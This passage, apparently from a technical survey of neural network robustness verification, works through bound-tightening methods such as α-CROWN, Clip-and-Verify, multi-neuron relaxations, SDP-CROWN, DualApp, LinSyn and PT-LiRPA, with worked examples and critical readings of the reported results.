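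d ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2 − αz₂ = 1 + (0.5 − α)x₁ + (0.5 + α)x₂.

The right-hand side is at most 1 + |0.5 − α| + 0.5 + α over the input square. CROWN's rule sets α = 1, which gives d ≤ 3. The bound has slope 2 in α when α > 0.5, so gradient descent lowers α. At α = 0.5 the bound is 2, the true maximum of d.

Every α from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps and keep the best bound so far. Stopping a linear programming solver early takes more care, because its current value may not be a valid bound.

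Optimising the intermediate bounds as well as the output bound takes much more computation. The α values that give the best bound on one neuron may be poor for another, so each bound needs its own set. In a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, a lower bound on one margin involves at most 768 slopes. The third hidden layer alone needs 512 bounds, a lower and an upper one for each neuron, and each involves up to 512 slopes, for a total of up to about 262,000.

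Optimising the slopes used to compute neuron ranges can tighten the output bound much more than optimising the output's slopes alone. In the example network, optimising only the slopes for the output raises its lower bound from −42 to −40.69. If the verifier also optimises the slope used to bound p₁, the limit on p₁ falls from 28 to 24.5 and the output bound rises to −36.75. The true minimum is −33. A linear program for p₁ also gives 24.5.

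On the MNIST queries in the table, α-CROWN took 4.9 seconds to CROWN's 3.5 and nearly halved the mean interval width, but the solver settled one fewer query. The remaining 269 unstable neurons per network seem to have been too many for the solver with either method's bounds.

### Clip-and-Verify

When the bounds are too loose to settle a query, a verifier can use branch and bound. It splits the query into two smaller ones, either by cutting the input region in half or by assuming that an unstable neuron is active in one and inactive in the other. It then computes bounds for each smaller query and splits again where necessary.

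Each split restricts the inputs, so it could tighten the intermediate bounds throughout the network. But hidden neurons outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, and there can be millions of cases. Verifiers therefore usually compute the intermediate bounds once, at the start, and then optimise only the output bound (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, *Clip-and-Verify*, 2025). The bounds inside a case are then looser than necessary, which leads to more splits.

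Their method tightens intermediate bounds inside each case by reusing linear bounds that the verifier has already computed. These bounds become constraints on the input in two ways:

- Suppose a case assumes that a neuron is inactive, so z ≤ 0. CROWN has already produced a linear function of the input that is never above z. That function must then be at most zero as well, which rules out part of the input region.
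- Suppose the verifier splits the input region and has a linear lower bound on the margin. Wherever this bound is positive, the network is already proved robust. Only the rest of the region still matters.

The tightened intermediate bounds hold only for the remaining inputs. This doesn't affect soundness, because the removed inputs either belong to another case or have already been verified.

Relaxed clipping uses such a constraint to shrink the input box. For each input coordinate, it sets the others to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, then solves for the coordinate's new limit. For example, if x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1 and the constraint is x₁ + x₂ + 1 ≤ 0, setting x₂ = −1 limits x₁ to at most 0. By symmetry, x₂ is also at most 0, so the box shrinks from [−1, 1]² to [−1, 0]².

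Suppose another neuron has the pre-activation w = 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5. Over the original box, w has a maximum of 3.5. Over the smaller box its maximum is 0.5, so the neuron is still unstable. But that maximum occurs at (0, 0), which violates the constraint.

Complete clipping avoids this error by applying the constraint directly to the neuron's bound. It subtracts the constraint, multiplied by a number β ≥ 0, from w:

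w ≤ max over the box of [2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 − β(x₁ + x₂ + 1)] = 0.5 − β + |2 − β| + |1 − β|.

The inequality holds for every β ≥ 0, since x₁ + x₂ + 1 is never positive on the remaining inputs. The β that minimises the bound gives the exact maximum of w over those inputs. The bound is piecewise linear in β, with breakpoints at β = 1 and β = 2. It falls from 3.5 at β = 0 to 0.5 at β = 1 and −0.5 at β = 2, then rises. So w ≤ −0.5, and the neuron is inactive in this case.

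Finding the best β for one constraint only requires sorting the points where the pieces meet, one for each input coordinate, and locating the one where the slope changes sign. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation as greedily solving a knapsack problem with divisible items. With several constraints, each has its own β, and the method adjusts them one at a time (coordinate ascent, when the aim is to raise a lower bound). A single pass may not reach the optimum, but any nonnegative β values give a sound bound.

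In one comparison, a round of coordinate ascent on a GPU took 0.0028 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations. Both had mean errors below 0.001.

Relaxed clipping takes even less computation, because it shrinks the box once and then re-evaluates each neuron's stored linear bound over the new box. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per case, while recomputing all the bounds took about 10 seconds. When a network has many unstable neurons, the verifier applies complete clipping only to those selected by a scoring rule, and the smaller box tightens the bounds of the rest.

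The benefit differs between benchmarks. The table compares α,β-CROWN with and without complete clipping on three VNN-COMP benchmarks where the verifier splits the input region. α,β-CROWN combines α-CROWN with branch and bound.

| Benchmark | Verified without clipping | Verified with complete clipping | Fall in number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 40 | 40 | 96% |
| acasxu | 138 | 139 | 79% |
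| nn4sys | 194 | 194 | 52% |

Here the number of cases falls sharply, but the number of verified properties hardly changes. Fewer cases also don't always mean less time. On nn4sys, complete clipping left fewer cases than relaxed clipping but took 2,846 seconds instead of 1,194, because it does more work on each case.

Without this saving, the verifier may not finish harder proofs. One task was to verify the stability of a controller for a two-dimensional model of a quadrotor. Without clipping, the verifier hadn't finished after three days. It finished in about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 with complete clipping. On a version with a larger region of states, it finished within the time limit only with complete clipping.

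With clipping, the verifier also proved more properties on the larger image classifiers, where it splits neurons instead of the input. The count rose from 119 to 126 on a CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The certified share didn't change on some smaller CIFAR-10 networks. On one of them it stayed at 45.5%, but the average time per verified image fell from 5.3 to 1.4 seconds.

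### The single-neuron barrier

The linear program for the neuron s = a₁ + a₂ − 2.5 proved only that s ≤ 0.5, but the true maximum is −0.5. More computation doesn't tighten this bound, because the program already used the exact ranges of z₁ and z₂ and the tightest possible relaxation of each ReLU.

This limit applies to all methods that relax each neuron separately. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* showed in 2019 that their bounds can't be tighter than those of a linear program that uses the triangle relaxation for every unstable ReLU and computes the intermediate bounds in the same way. IBP and CROWN usually give looser bounds than this linear program. According to *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, α-CROWN can match its bounds but not improve on them.

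In the two-neuron example, the linear program reaches its maximum at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where z₁ and z₂ are both 1. The real neurons output 1 each, but the upper line allows each of them 1.5. That value is a weighted average of the outputs at the two ends of the range, 0 at z = −2 and 2 at z = 2, with three quarters of the weight on the upper end. Any convex relaxation of either neuron alone must allow this average. But z₁ reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), where z₂ is 0, so the averages for the two neurons can't both have most of their weight on the upper end.

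The separate ranges describe a square in which z₁ and z₂ each run from −2 to 2. The reachable pairs satisfy |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, a diamond with half the area of the square. If we know this, we can prove a joint constraint:

a₁ + a₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1.

Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, the joint constraint gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, so s ≤ −0.5, which is exact. Adding the two separate upper lines gives only a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + 2.

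The mixed-integer program and branch-and-bound also get past the barrier, because they treat a neuron's on and off states as separate cases. Constraints that each involve several neurons can get past it within a linear program, without splitting the whole query.

### Constraints on a few neurons at a time

There are too many groups of neurons to choose from. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 pairs, and each pair allows several constraints. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) generates joint constraints for only two or three neurons in a single layer and uses ordinary single-neuron relaxations everywhere else.

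Shmuel and Katz decide which neurons' joint constraints are worth the extra computation using a score adapted from branch and bound, where a branching rule tries to find the neurons whose relaxation loosens the bounds most, because splitting those should help most. For each unstable neuron, their method assumes each of its states in turn and derives linear bounds on the network's output. It then combines the bounds for the different states and scores the neuron by the average width of the output range they leave. The method selects the two or three highest-scoring neurons in the layer with the largest total score.

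The next step is to find the constraints. In the simplest one for two ReLUs, each neuron contributes its output minus the slope of its upper line times its pre-activation, and the verifier looks for the smallest number that their sum can't exceed. In the example above this is the smallest t with

a₁ + a₂ − (z₁ + z₂)/2 ≤ t.

The method bounds the left-hand side in each of the four combinations of on and off. The left-hand side equals x₁ with both neurons on, −x₁ with both off, and x₂ and −x₂ in the two mixed cases. None of these can exceed 1, so t = 1. In a real network, the method finds the four limits by optimising over relaxed earlier layers, and keeps the largest so that the constraint holds in every combination. Other constraints use different patterns of signs to add and subtract the neurons' contributions. There are 4 patterns for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, which is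 why the groups are so small. Linear programs then use the new constraints to tighten the ranges of individual neurons.

Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, an existing verifier, and tested it on 344 robustness queries for fully connected MNIST networks. They applied it only to the initial bounds, before any splitting. The baseline, which used DeepPoly, settled 202 queries, and the new method settled 301. DeepPoly's relaxation is equivalent to CROWN's. A version that generated joint constraints for nearly all neurons settled only 94, mostly because it ran out of time.

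Of the 99 additional queries settled, 65 came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number settled rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. On another network, both methods settled 18 out of 36. For four of the six networks, all the queries concerned a single test image with different perturbation sizes, so the result is weak evidence about other images. On one network, joint constraints for nearly all neurons did best, settling 36 queries against 29.

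### Cuts inferred from finished cases

BICCOS obtains joint constraints from the branch-and-bound search. Zhou and colleagues call these conflict-driven cuts, where a cut is an extra linear constraint that removes part of a relaxation.

Suppose the verifier has proved the case in which neurons 3 and 7 are active and neuron 9 is inactive. No adversarial example can then have this combination of states. In terms of the binary variables,

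δ₃ + δ₇ + (1 − δ₉) ≤ 2.

The left-hand side equals 3 for the combination already proved and at most 2 for every other combination, so the cut removes no adversarial example. In a relaxation the variables can take fractional values, and the cut also removes points such as δ₃ = δ₇ = 0.9 and δ₉ = 0.1, where the left-hand side is 2.7. This can tighten the bounds in parts of the search that haven't split these three neurons.

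A cut on fewer neurons rules out more combinations. If the proof holds without the assumption about neuron 9, the verifier can use δ₃ + δ₇ ≤ 1, which rules out twice as many.

Such a cut applies only to possible adversarial examples, unlike the joint constraint in the previous example, which describes how the network behaves. Many ordinary inputs may have neurons 3 and 7 active and neuron 9 inactive. Any neuron range computed with the cut also covers only possible adversarial examples, so it would be wrong to reuse it for a different property of the same network.

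Cuts and clipping work on different parts of the problem, and their benefits partly add up. On oval22, a set of difficult CIFAR-10 queries, the same branch-and-bound verifier proved 20 properties on its own, 22 with clipping, 25 with BICCOS cuts and 27 with both. At most 29 could be proved, because attacks had already disproved the rest.

### Euclidean balls and SDP-CROWN

So far each pixel could change by up to ε independently of the others. An l2 ball instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A verifier that uses one interval per pixel replaces this ball with a much larger box that encloses it. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the corners of the box are √784 = 28 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

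CROWN can handle the ball at the input exactly. Its bounds become loose at the activation functions, where its linear relaxations have to hold for every combination of pre-activations within their separate ranges. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, distinguish two kinds of looseness. Geometric loss comes from replacing the set of reachable pre-activations with a larger, simpler set. Functional loss arises when the linear bounds on the ReLUs are looser than the simpler set allows. Over a box, all of α-CROWN's looseness within a layer is geometric, because some choice of slopes gives the exact minimum.

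The original SDP-CROWN, from 2025, reduces the geometric loss by intersecting the box with an ellipsoid. It derives its linear bounds from semidefinite programming (SDP) without solving a semidefinite program for each one. To keep the calculation fast, the ellipsoid's axes must be parallel to the neurons' coordinate axes. Multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts the ellipsoid, so the method encloses the result in a larger one that meets this condition.

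An example with two neurons shows how loose the bounds can be. Let the input lie in a disc of radius 1, with z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂. The reachable pairs form a thin tilted ellipse, and the difference z₁ − z₂ = 0.2x₂ never exceeds 0.2. The separate ranges of z₁ and z₂ allow a difference of 2.01. The enclosing ellipse that SDP-CROWN computes is a circle of radius √2, which still allows a difference of 2. This circle is ten times wider than the reachable ellipse in the ellipse's narrow direction. Chiu and colleagues show that this factor is in general the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the suitably scaled weight matrix, so it can be arbitrarily large.

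Their new version, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the tilted ellipsoid instead of enclosing it in a simpler shape. It describes the pre-activations as Wx + b, with x in the earlier ellipsoid. This is exact for the first layer when the input set is an l2 ball. In later layers, the errors from earlier layers remain, but multiplying by the weights adds no new ones.

The new version also reduces functional loss. The original method optimised its slopes only within the family that α-CROWN uses for a box. The new one can use any slope, and computes an offset that makes the resulting linear bound valid.

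Finding the best offset would require a dense semidefinite constraint at each step, which is too slow for large networks. The method instead uses a stricter condition that is easy to check, which compares each diagonal entry of a matrix with the sizes of the other entries in its row. This keeps the bound sound but may make it less tight. Rescaling the matrix and optimising the scale factors recovers part of the lost tightness. In a convolutional layer, most of the entries are zero, so the check can skip them.

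Chiu and colleagues tested the method on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without a penalty on their Lipschitz constant, a measure of how much the output can change when the input changes. In these tests they used the tilted ellipsoid only for the first layer. "Best earlier verifier" in the table is the highest result among the original SDP-CROWN, α-CROWN, its branch-and-bound extension β-CROWN, BICCOS and a simple bound based on the Lipschitz constant.

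| Network | Correct under PGD | Best earlier verifier | Affine-image SDP-CROWN | With branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-small NOR | 98% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV | 98.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR | 75.5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 63.5% | 13.5% | 39.5% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 53% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

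Without branch and bound, certified accuracy rises by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier verifier. This closes 41% to 88% of the gap between certified and empirical robustness, with empirical robustness measured using only the PGD attack. With branch and bound, the gains are 27 to 63.5 points.

The new method takes about 21 to 25 seconds per image on the CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 7 to 8 for the original SDP-CROWN. It is still much faster than β-CROWN and BICCOS, which averaged around 100 seconds or more and certified far fewer images.

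On nine networks whose training did limit the Lipschitz constant, the gain over the original SDP-CROWN was only 2 to 11.5 points, because the simpler ellipsoid is already nearly tight on those networks and there was much less geometric loss to remove.

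## Using sampled activations to choose sound relaxations

Most of the methods in the previous section narrow a neuron's proved range. A verifier can instead keep that range and use sampled activations to choose among the relaxations that are valid over it. An unstable neuron has infinitely many such relaxations, and any of them gives a valid bound, so the samples can affect only how tight the bound is.

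Suppose a ReLU neuron has a proved range of [−6, 4], and inputs sampled from the ball give pre-activations between −1 and 3. CROWN's rule sets the lower slope to 0 because 4 is smaller than 6. At z = 3 the neuron outputs 3 and the line gives 0, so the relaxation loses up to 3 on the sampled range. A slope of 1 is also sound and loses at most 1 on that range, at z = −1. A slope of 0.75 is sound too and loses at most 0.75.

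The samples can't improve the upper line. CROWN already uses the line joining (−6, 0) and (4, 4), and any line that is at or above ReLU at both −6 and 4 is at or above CROWN's line between those points. A line fitted to the sampled range would join (−1, 0) and (3, 3), but it would be unsound because at z = 4 it gives 3.75, while ReLU gives 4.

A closer fit to the samples doesn't guarantee a tighter output bound. If the output is a = ReLU(z), slope 0 gives the exact minimum, 0, while slope 1 gives a ≥ z and so a bound of only −6, the verifier's lower bound on z. If the output is a − z, slope 1 gives the exact minimum, 0, and slope 0 gives −4. Fitting the samples is therefore only a rule of thumb, like minimising the area, whereas α-CROWN optimises the bound itself.

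### How DualApp places its lines

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DualApp*, apply the idea to S-shaped activation functions such as the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. (The work appeared in 2023 as *A Tale of Two Approximations*.) These functions have no straight pieces, so there is often a choice of upper line as well as lower line. DualApp handles the hidden layers in order:

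1. It computes a proved range for each neuron, using the relaxations of the earlier layers.
2. It estimates the true range from values that the neuron actually takes. The sampling version runs random inputs from the ball through the network and records the smallest and largest pre-activation at every neuron. The gradient version takes two steps from the original image for each neuron, one in the direction that raises its pre-activation and one in the direction that lowers it, and records the results.
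3. For the upper line, it tries the tangent to the curve at the upper end of the estimated range. If this tangent falls below the curve anywhere on the proved range, DualApp uses the tangent that also passes through the curve at the lower end of the proved range. The lower line follows the mirror image of this rule. Where the straight line joining the two ends of the curve is sound, DualApp uses that, since no sound line on the same side is tighter.
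4. It uses the new lines to compute proved ranges for the next layer.

Suppose a sigmoid neuron has proved range [0, 4] and sampled range [0.5, 1.5]. The curve bends downward throughout the proved range, so every tangent to it is a sound upper line. The table compares DualApp's choice with those of two other verifiers, VeriNet and NeWise.

| Upper line touches the curve at | Largest error on the sampled range | Error at z = 4 |
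|---|---|---|
| z = 4, the end of the proved range (NeWise) | 0.298 | 0 |
| z = 2, the middle of the proved range (VeriNet) | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| z = 1.5, the end of the sampled range (DualApp) | 0.046 | 0.208 |

DualApp's line is tightest where the samples lie and loosest at the far end, but the errors there matter little if the true range is close to the sampled one.

The check in step 3 matters when the proved range includes both the convex and concave parts of the sigmoid. If the proved range is [−4, 4] and the sampled upper end is 1, the tangent at 1 is about −0.25 at z = −4, which is below the sigmoid's value of 0.02. DualApp would reject this tangent as an upper bound and use the line that passes through the curve at −4 and touches it near 1.54.

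Wu and colleagues prove that where the curve bends downward beyond the true upper end of the range, the tangent at that end is tighter over the true range than any tangent further out. This partly justifies the rule, because it favours moving the tangent point inward from the end of the proved range. But the sampled end usually lies inside the true range, and the theorem doesn't cover tangents there.

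### What DualApp gains

Wu and colleagues evaluated the method on 84 convolutional and fully connected networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, measuring the average certified radius under l-infinity perturbations. Their main comparison used 17 sigmoid networks, with 100 images per dataset and 1,000 samples per image. The other verifiers were VeriNet, NeWise, DeepCert and RobustVerifier. DeepCert uses a tangent parallel to the opposite line in some cases, and RobustVerifier expands the activation function around the middle of the proved range.

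| Network | DualApp | NeWise | DeepCert | VeriNet | RobustVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8-layer convolutional | 0.11412 | 0.09559 | 0.08782 | 0.08819 | 0.06853 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8-layer convolutional | 0.14119 | 0.14551 | 0.12448 | 0.12376 | 0.08246 |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 neurons | 0.00633 | 0.00575 | 0.00607 | 0.00616 | 0.00519 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 layers of 700 neurons | 0.00428 | 0.00348 | 0.00427 | 0.00426 | 0.00397 |

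The paper's headline improvement of 71.22% comes from comparing DualApp with RobustVerifier in the second row of the table, but NeWise does better than both on that network. Compared with the best of the four other methods on each network, DualApp's median gain is about 2%, and 15 of the 17 results are gains of between 0.2% and 4.2%. The other two are a 19% gain in the first row and a 3% loss in the second.

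DualApp took roughly 3 to 42 times as long as the other tools, though Wu and colleagues describe the extra running time as small. The largest ratio was on a tiny network, where DualApp took 0.84 seconds instead of 0.02. On the larger networks it took about 15 to 45 seconds, compared with 1 to 13 for the other tools.

These figures don't translate into gap closure, because they are average radii and the comparison includes no attacks.

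### Tight neurons and tight networks

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one that developed CROWN, introduced NeWise in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*. They start with a small network in which bounding lines closer to the activation function give a worse output bound. The network has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two sigmoid neurons with pre-activations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which both range from −2 to 2.

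The lines that enclose the smallest area bound the margin between −0.079 and 6.073, which doesn't prove the network robust because the lower limit is negative. Tangents at the ends of the range enclose a larger area, but they bound the margin between 0.177 and 5.817, which does prove robustness. An optimiser that adjusts the lines to tighten the output bound raises the lower limit to 0.307. It uses smallest-area lines for some of the bounds and end tangents for the rest.

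This can happen because the final bound depends on the lines' values at a single worst-case input, while the area measures their error over the whole range. At z = 2, the smallest-area upper line gives 0.935, while the sigmoid is 0.881. The tangent at z = 2 is exact there, so it is the better choice if the worst case for the margin has this neuron at that end of its range, however loose the tangent is in the middle.

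The same problem appears in trained networks. In a comparison on 20 sigmoid networks, with 100 images each, VeriNet found the larger average radius on 13 and DeepCert on 7. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues compared the two verifiers' intermediate bounds, neuron by neuron, on two networks with five hidden layers. On the network where VeriNet had the larger radius, its intervals were mostly narrower than DeepCert's from the second layer on. On the other network, VeriNet's intervals grew wider relative to DeepCert's from layer to layer. Two networks are not much evidence, but the pattern agrees with the earlier worked example, where one loose intermediate bound caused most of the output error.

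Zhang and colleagues call a set of relaxations network-wise tightest if no other sound set would raise the lower bound or reduce the upper bound on any output. Neuron-wise tightness measures each neuron's bounding lines separately. For a network with one hidden layer, gradient descent can find the network-wise tightest lines. With more layers, the problem is no longer convex, because the lines chosen in one layer determine the ranges over which the next layer's lines must be sound.

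NeWise uses tangents at the ends of the proved range. Zhang and colleagues prove that this choice is network-wise tightest if every weight after the first layer is non-negative and each input's first-layer weights all have the same sign. All neurons then reach their maximum at the same corner of the input ball, and their minimum at the opposite corner. But interval arithmetic, a much simpler method, is also exact for each class score in such a network, because its only error comes from combining values that don't occur together.

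The paper's figure of "up to 251.28%" comes from this special case, on a network trained on MNIST with non-negative weights and three layers of 700 neurons with tanh, another S-shaped function. The figure is the increase over DeepCert in the standard deviation of the radii across images, though the abstract describes it as an improvement in certified bounds. Zhang and colleagues treat a larger deviation as a sign that a method is more sensitive to differences between images. The average radius on that network rose by 171%, from 0.0016 to 0.0044.

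Among networks with both positive and negative weights, NeWise gave larger average radii than the three other methods on all 11 convolutional networks tested, but its average radii were about 5% to 12% smaller than those from DeepCert and VeriNet on all nine fully connected networks.

### Ti-Lin and max-pooling

A max-pooling neuron outputs the largest of several inputs, so its relaxation needs planes instead of lines. Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, derive the pair of planes that encloses the smallest volume over the inputs' proved ranges. Their verifier is called Ti-Lin.

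For example, let x₁ lie in [0, 4] and x₂ in [1, 2]. The maximum is never below either input, so x₁ and x₂ are both sound lower bounds. Ti-Lin uses x₁ because its range has the higher midpoint. The upper plane is 0.75x₁ + x₂, which equals the maximum at three corners of the box and exceeds it by 1 at (4, 2).

Ti-Lin doesn't sample here, although samples could help with the lower bound. A verifier could use them to choose the input that was most often the largest, and the bound would still be sound.

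On 13 networks with ReLU and max-pooling, tested on ten images each, Ti-Lin's certified radii were up to 43% larger than DeepPoly's. The largest improvement over CNN-Cert, an older tool, is 235.54% in the paper's text but 253.54% in the abstract, so one figure is presumably a typo. These gains come from neuron-wise tightness, which evidently can help a great deal when the earlier relaxation was very loose.

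For S-shaped activation functions, Ti-Lin tries to place a tangent at the neuron's pre-activation for the unperturbed image, which takes only one run of the network to observe. In the l-infinity comparisons with VeriNet and DeepCert that Xiao and colleagues report, Ti-Lin never improved on the better of the two by as much as 2%.

### LinSyn

DualApp and Ti-Lin rely on rules derived for a particular kind of function. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) uses samples to find lines for activation functions that have no such rules. The samples are evenly spaced points in the neuron's proved input range, not activations from running the network.

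A linear program finds the line with the smallest area under it that stays at or above the function at every sample point. For the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], with samples at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75, this line is 0.204z + 0.511. It is not yet sound, because the curve rises up to 0.016 above it between the second and third samples.

LinSyn estimates this excess with a fast local optimiser and raises the line by that amount plus a small margin. The solver dReal then checks the line over the whole proved range, splitting the range into smaller pieces where necessary. If the check fails, LinSyn raises the line by another 0.000001 and tries again. The guarantee comes from dReal, so a poor set of samples makes the line looser but never unsound.

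Paulsen and Wang compared LinSyn with the standard method in AutoLiRPA, a verification framework that breaks a complicated function into simple operations and bounds each one. For example, the Swish function is z multiplied by σ(z), and bounding the two factors separately partly ignores that both depend on the same z. Each network was tested on 100 inputs, and the shares in the table are of the inputs it classified correctly.

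| Network | Certified by AutoLiRPA | Certified by LinSyn | Time, AutoLiRPA | Time, LinSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 34% | 76% | 15 s | 796 s |
| MNIST, GELU | 1% | 72% | 359 s | 814 s |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 3% | 35% | 69 s | 1,077 s |
| Film reviews, recurrent network with sigmoid and tanh | 93% | 91% | 37 s | 1,074 s |

The last network multiplies functions of two separate variables, so bounding the factors separately loses less, and LinSyn has no advantage. Most of the gain on the other networks probably comes from treating the activation function as a whole, which sampling makes possible without a hand-derived rule.

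### When samples miss the worst case

A sampled range helps least when the neuron's extreme values are rare among the samples. In the ReLU example, if some input drives z to −6, the slope-1 line is 6 below the ReLU there, while the slope-0 line is exact. In the sigmoid example, DualApp's line is the loosest of the three if z reaches 4. The final bound depends on the worst-case input, which random sampling is unlikely to find.

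Using very few samples makes this worse, but adding more has limited effect. Wu and colleagues found that the certified radius rose with the number of samples and almost stopped rising at about 1,000. They conclude that further samples no longer improve the estimated range, but the estimate can still be far from the true range. As in the earlier example of a neuron that adds up 784 pixels, the sampled range can remain a narrow band around the value for the unperturbed image. DualApp's tangent point may then be close to the one that Ti-Lin gets from a single run.

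The gradient version searches for each neuron's extreme values, and it gave larger certified radii than random sampling on all 16 networks where Wu and colleagues compared the two. It takes longer because it needs a separate gradient for every neuron. They attribute the improvement to estimates closer to the true ranges, but that doesn't fully explain why the best step was about 0.45ε per pixel, since a full step of ε would usually reach more extreme values. A tangent point somewhat inside the true range may therefore be better than one at its end.

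A misleading sample can make the verifier miss a certificate that the standard lines would have given, but it can't produce a false one. The verifier can avoid missing such certificates by computing the output bound with both sets of lines and keeping the tighter result, which roughly doubles the computation needed for the bound.

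## Replacing proved ranges with sampled ones

DualApp uses samples to place its lines but keeps every neuron's proved range, so its certificates are still proofs. PT-LiRPA, by Marzari and colleagues, replaces the proved ranges with sampled ones and passes them to a verifier such as CROWN, which uses them as if they were proved. (LiRPA, short for linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis, is a general name for CROWN and its relatives, and PT stands for "probabilistically tightened".) A sampled range is never wider than the true one, so a certificate based on it can be wrong. PT-LiRPA therefore offers statistical confidence instead of proof.

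### How PT-LiRPA works

1. Draw n inputs uniformly at random from the ball and run them through the network.
2. Record the smallest and largest pre-activation at every hidden neuron.
3. Optionally, widen each range by a correction that depends on how far apart the most extreme samples are.
4. Run CROWN, or a newer verifier of the same family, with these ranges as the intermediate bounds.

If the result is inconclusive, the method uses branch and bound to split the problem into smaller cases and samples new ranges in each. When a case assumes that a neuron is active, the method discards the samples in which that neuron is inactive, and vice versa. A PGD attack runs alongside to look for adversarial examples.

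On the worked network with two inputs, Marzari and colleagues draw 10,000 samples.

| Ranges given to CROWN | p₁ | p₂ | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | [−36, 28] | [0, 32] | −42 |
| Samples | [−35.96, 21.9] | [0, 19.91] | −34.4 |
| Samples with correction | [−36.21, 22.28] | [0, 19.92] | −34.91 |
| Exact | [−36, 22] | [0, 20] | −34.55 |

The lower bound from the raw samples is slightly higher than CROWN's bound from the exact ranges, which is possible only because the sampled ranges are too narrow. It is still valid because it does not exceed the true minimum of y, which is −33. The relaxation is loose enough to offset the error in the sampled ranges.

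The correction makes the range for p₁ wider than the true one, but some other upper limits are still too low. The corrected upper limit for p₂ is 19.92, and the true maximum is 20. For z₁ in the first layer, the corrected limit is 6.99, and the true maximum is 7. These errors are tiny, but the network has only two inputs, and sampling should work best with so few. Marzari and colleagues point out a similar error at the output. Applying the corrected sampling directly to y, without CROWN, gives an upper limit of 18.83, just below the true maximum.

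They reasonably take this as a reason to combine sampling with CROWN, because CROWN's last step minimises a linear function over the whole ball, so the samples affect only the lines that relax the neurons. But this protection is limited, because if the sampled ranges shrank to a single point, every neuron would look stable. CROWN would then find the exact minimum of the linear function that the network follows near that point, and the network's output could fall far below that minimum wherever neurons change state.

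### A guarantee for part of the ball

The weaker guarantee uses Samuel Wilks's 1942 result on tolerance limits, which contain a chosen share of a population. The user picks a coverage R and a confidence ψ. With probability at least ψ, the output bound holds on at least a fraction R of the ball's volume. The result makes no assumption about how the pre-activations are distributed.

For one neuron, Marzari and colleagues give the probability that the range of n samples covers a fraction R of the ball as 1 − Rⁿ. The checks and sample sizes below are not from their paper unless attributed to it. The formula is correct for a single limit of the range, because the largest sample has less than a fraction R of the ball below it only if all n samples fall in the lowest fraction R, which happens with probability Rⁿ.

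A range has two limits, however, and the samples can miss at both ends. For a pre-activation that varies continuously, the probability is

1 − nRⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)Rⁿ.

The one-sided formula can't be right here, as the case n = 1 shows. A single sample gives a range of zero width, which covers nothing, but the formula gives it a 50% chance of covering half the ball. With 59 samples and R = 0.95, the one-sided formula gives 95% confidence, while the two-sided one gives 80%.

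A network with m neurons needs all its ranges to be right together. Proposition 3.2 in the paper allows each neuron to miss a fraction (1 − R)/m of the ball, and requires

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m)

samples for every neuron. Take R = 0.999 and ψ = 0.99, the values from the worked example, and a network with 2,048 neurons. The formula then requires about 25 million samples per neuron, or 30.7 million with the two-sided correction. The main experiments used 350,000. For that number the proposition supports a coverage of about 93%, or 91% with the correction.

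In their worked example, Marzari and colleagues describe 10,000 samples as sufficient, but their formula requires about 24,000 for four neurons. The proposition also requires a separate set of samples for each neuron, but the algorithm reuses one set for all of them. This is harmless, because adding up the neurons' error probabilities gives nearly the same sample size without assuming independence.

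A larger problem is that the guarantee covers only a share of the ball's volume, and an adversary can choose an input from the rest. In the ball around an MNIST image, the points where every pixel changes by at least 0.9ε make up 0.1⁷⁸⁴ of the volume, so a guarantee with 99.9% coverage could exclude all of them. PGD often ends at or near such points, because its steps push most pixels to the edge of the ball.

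Volume is a reasonable measure if the perturbations really are random, as with some kinds of sensor noise. But in that case, testing the classifier directly on random inputs is easier and gives the same kind of guarantee about labels with far fewer samples. If 4,603 random inputs from the ball all get the correct label, we can say with 99% confidence that at least 99.9% of the ball does. This holds for a network of any size.

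### A guarantee for every point

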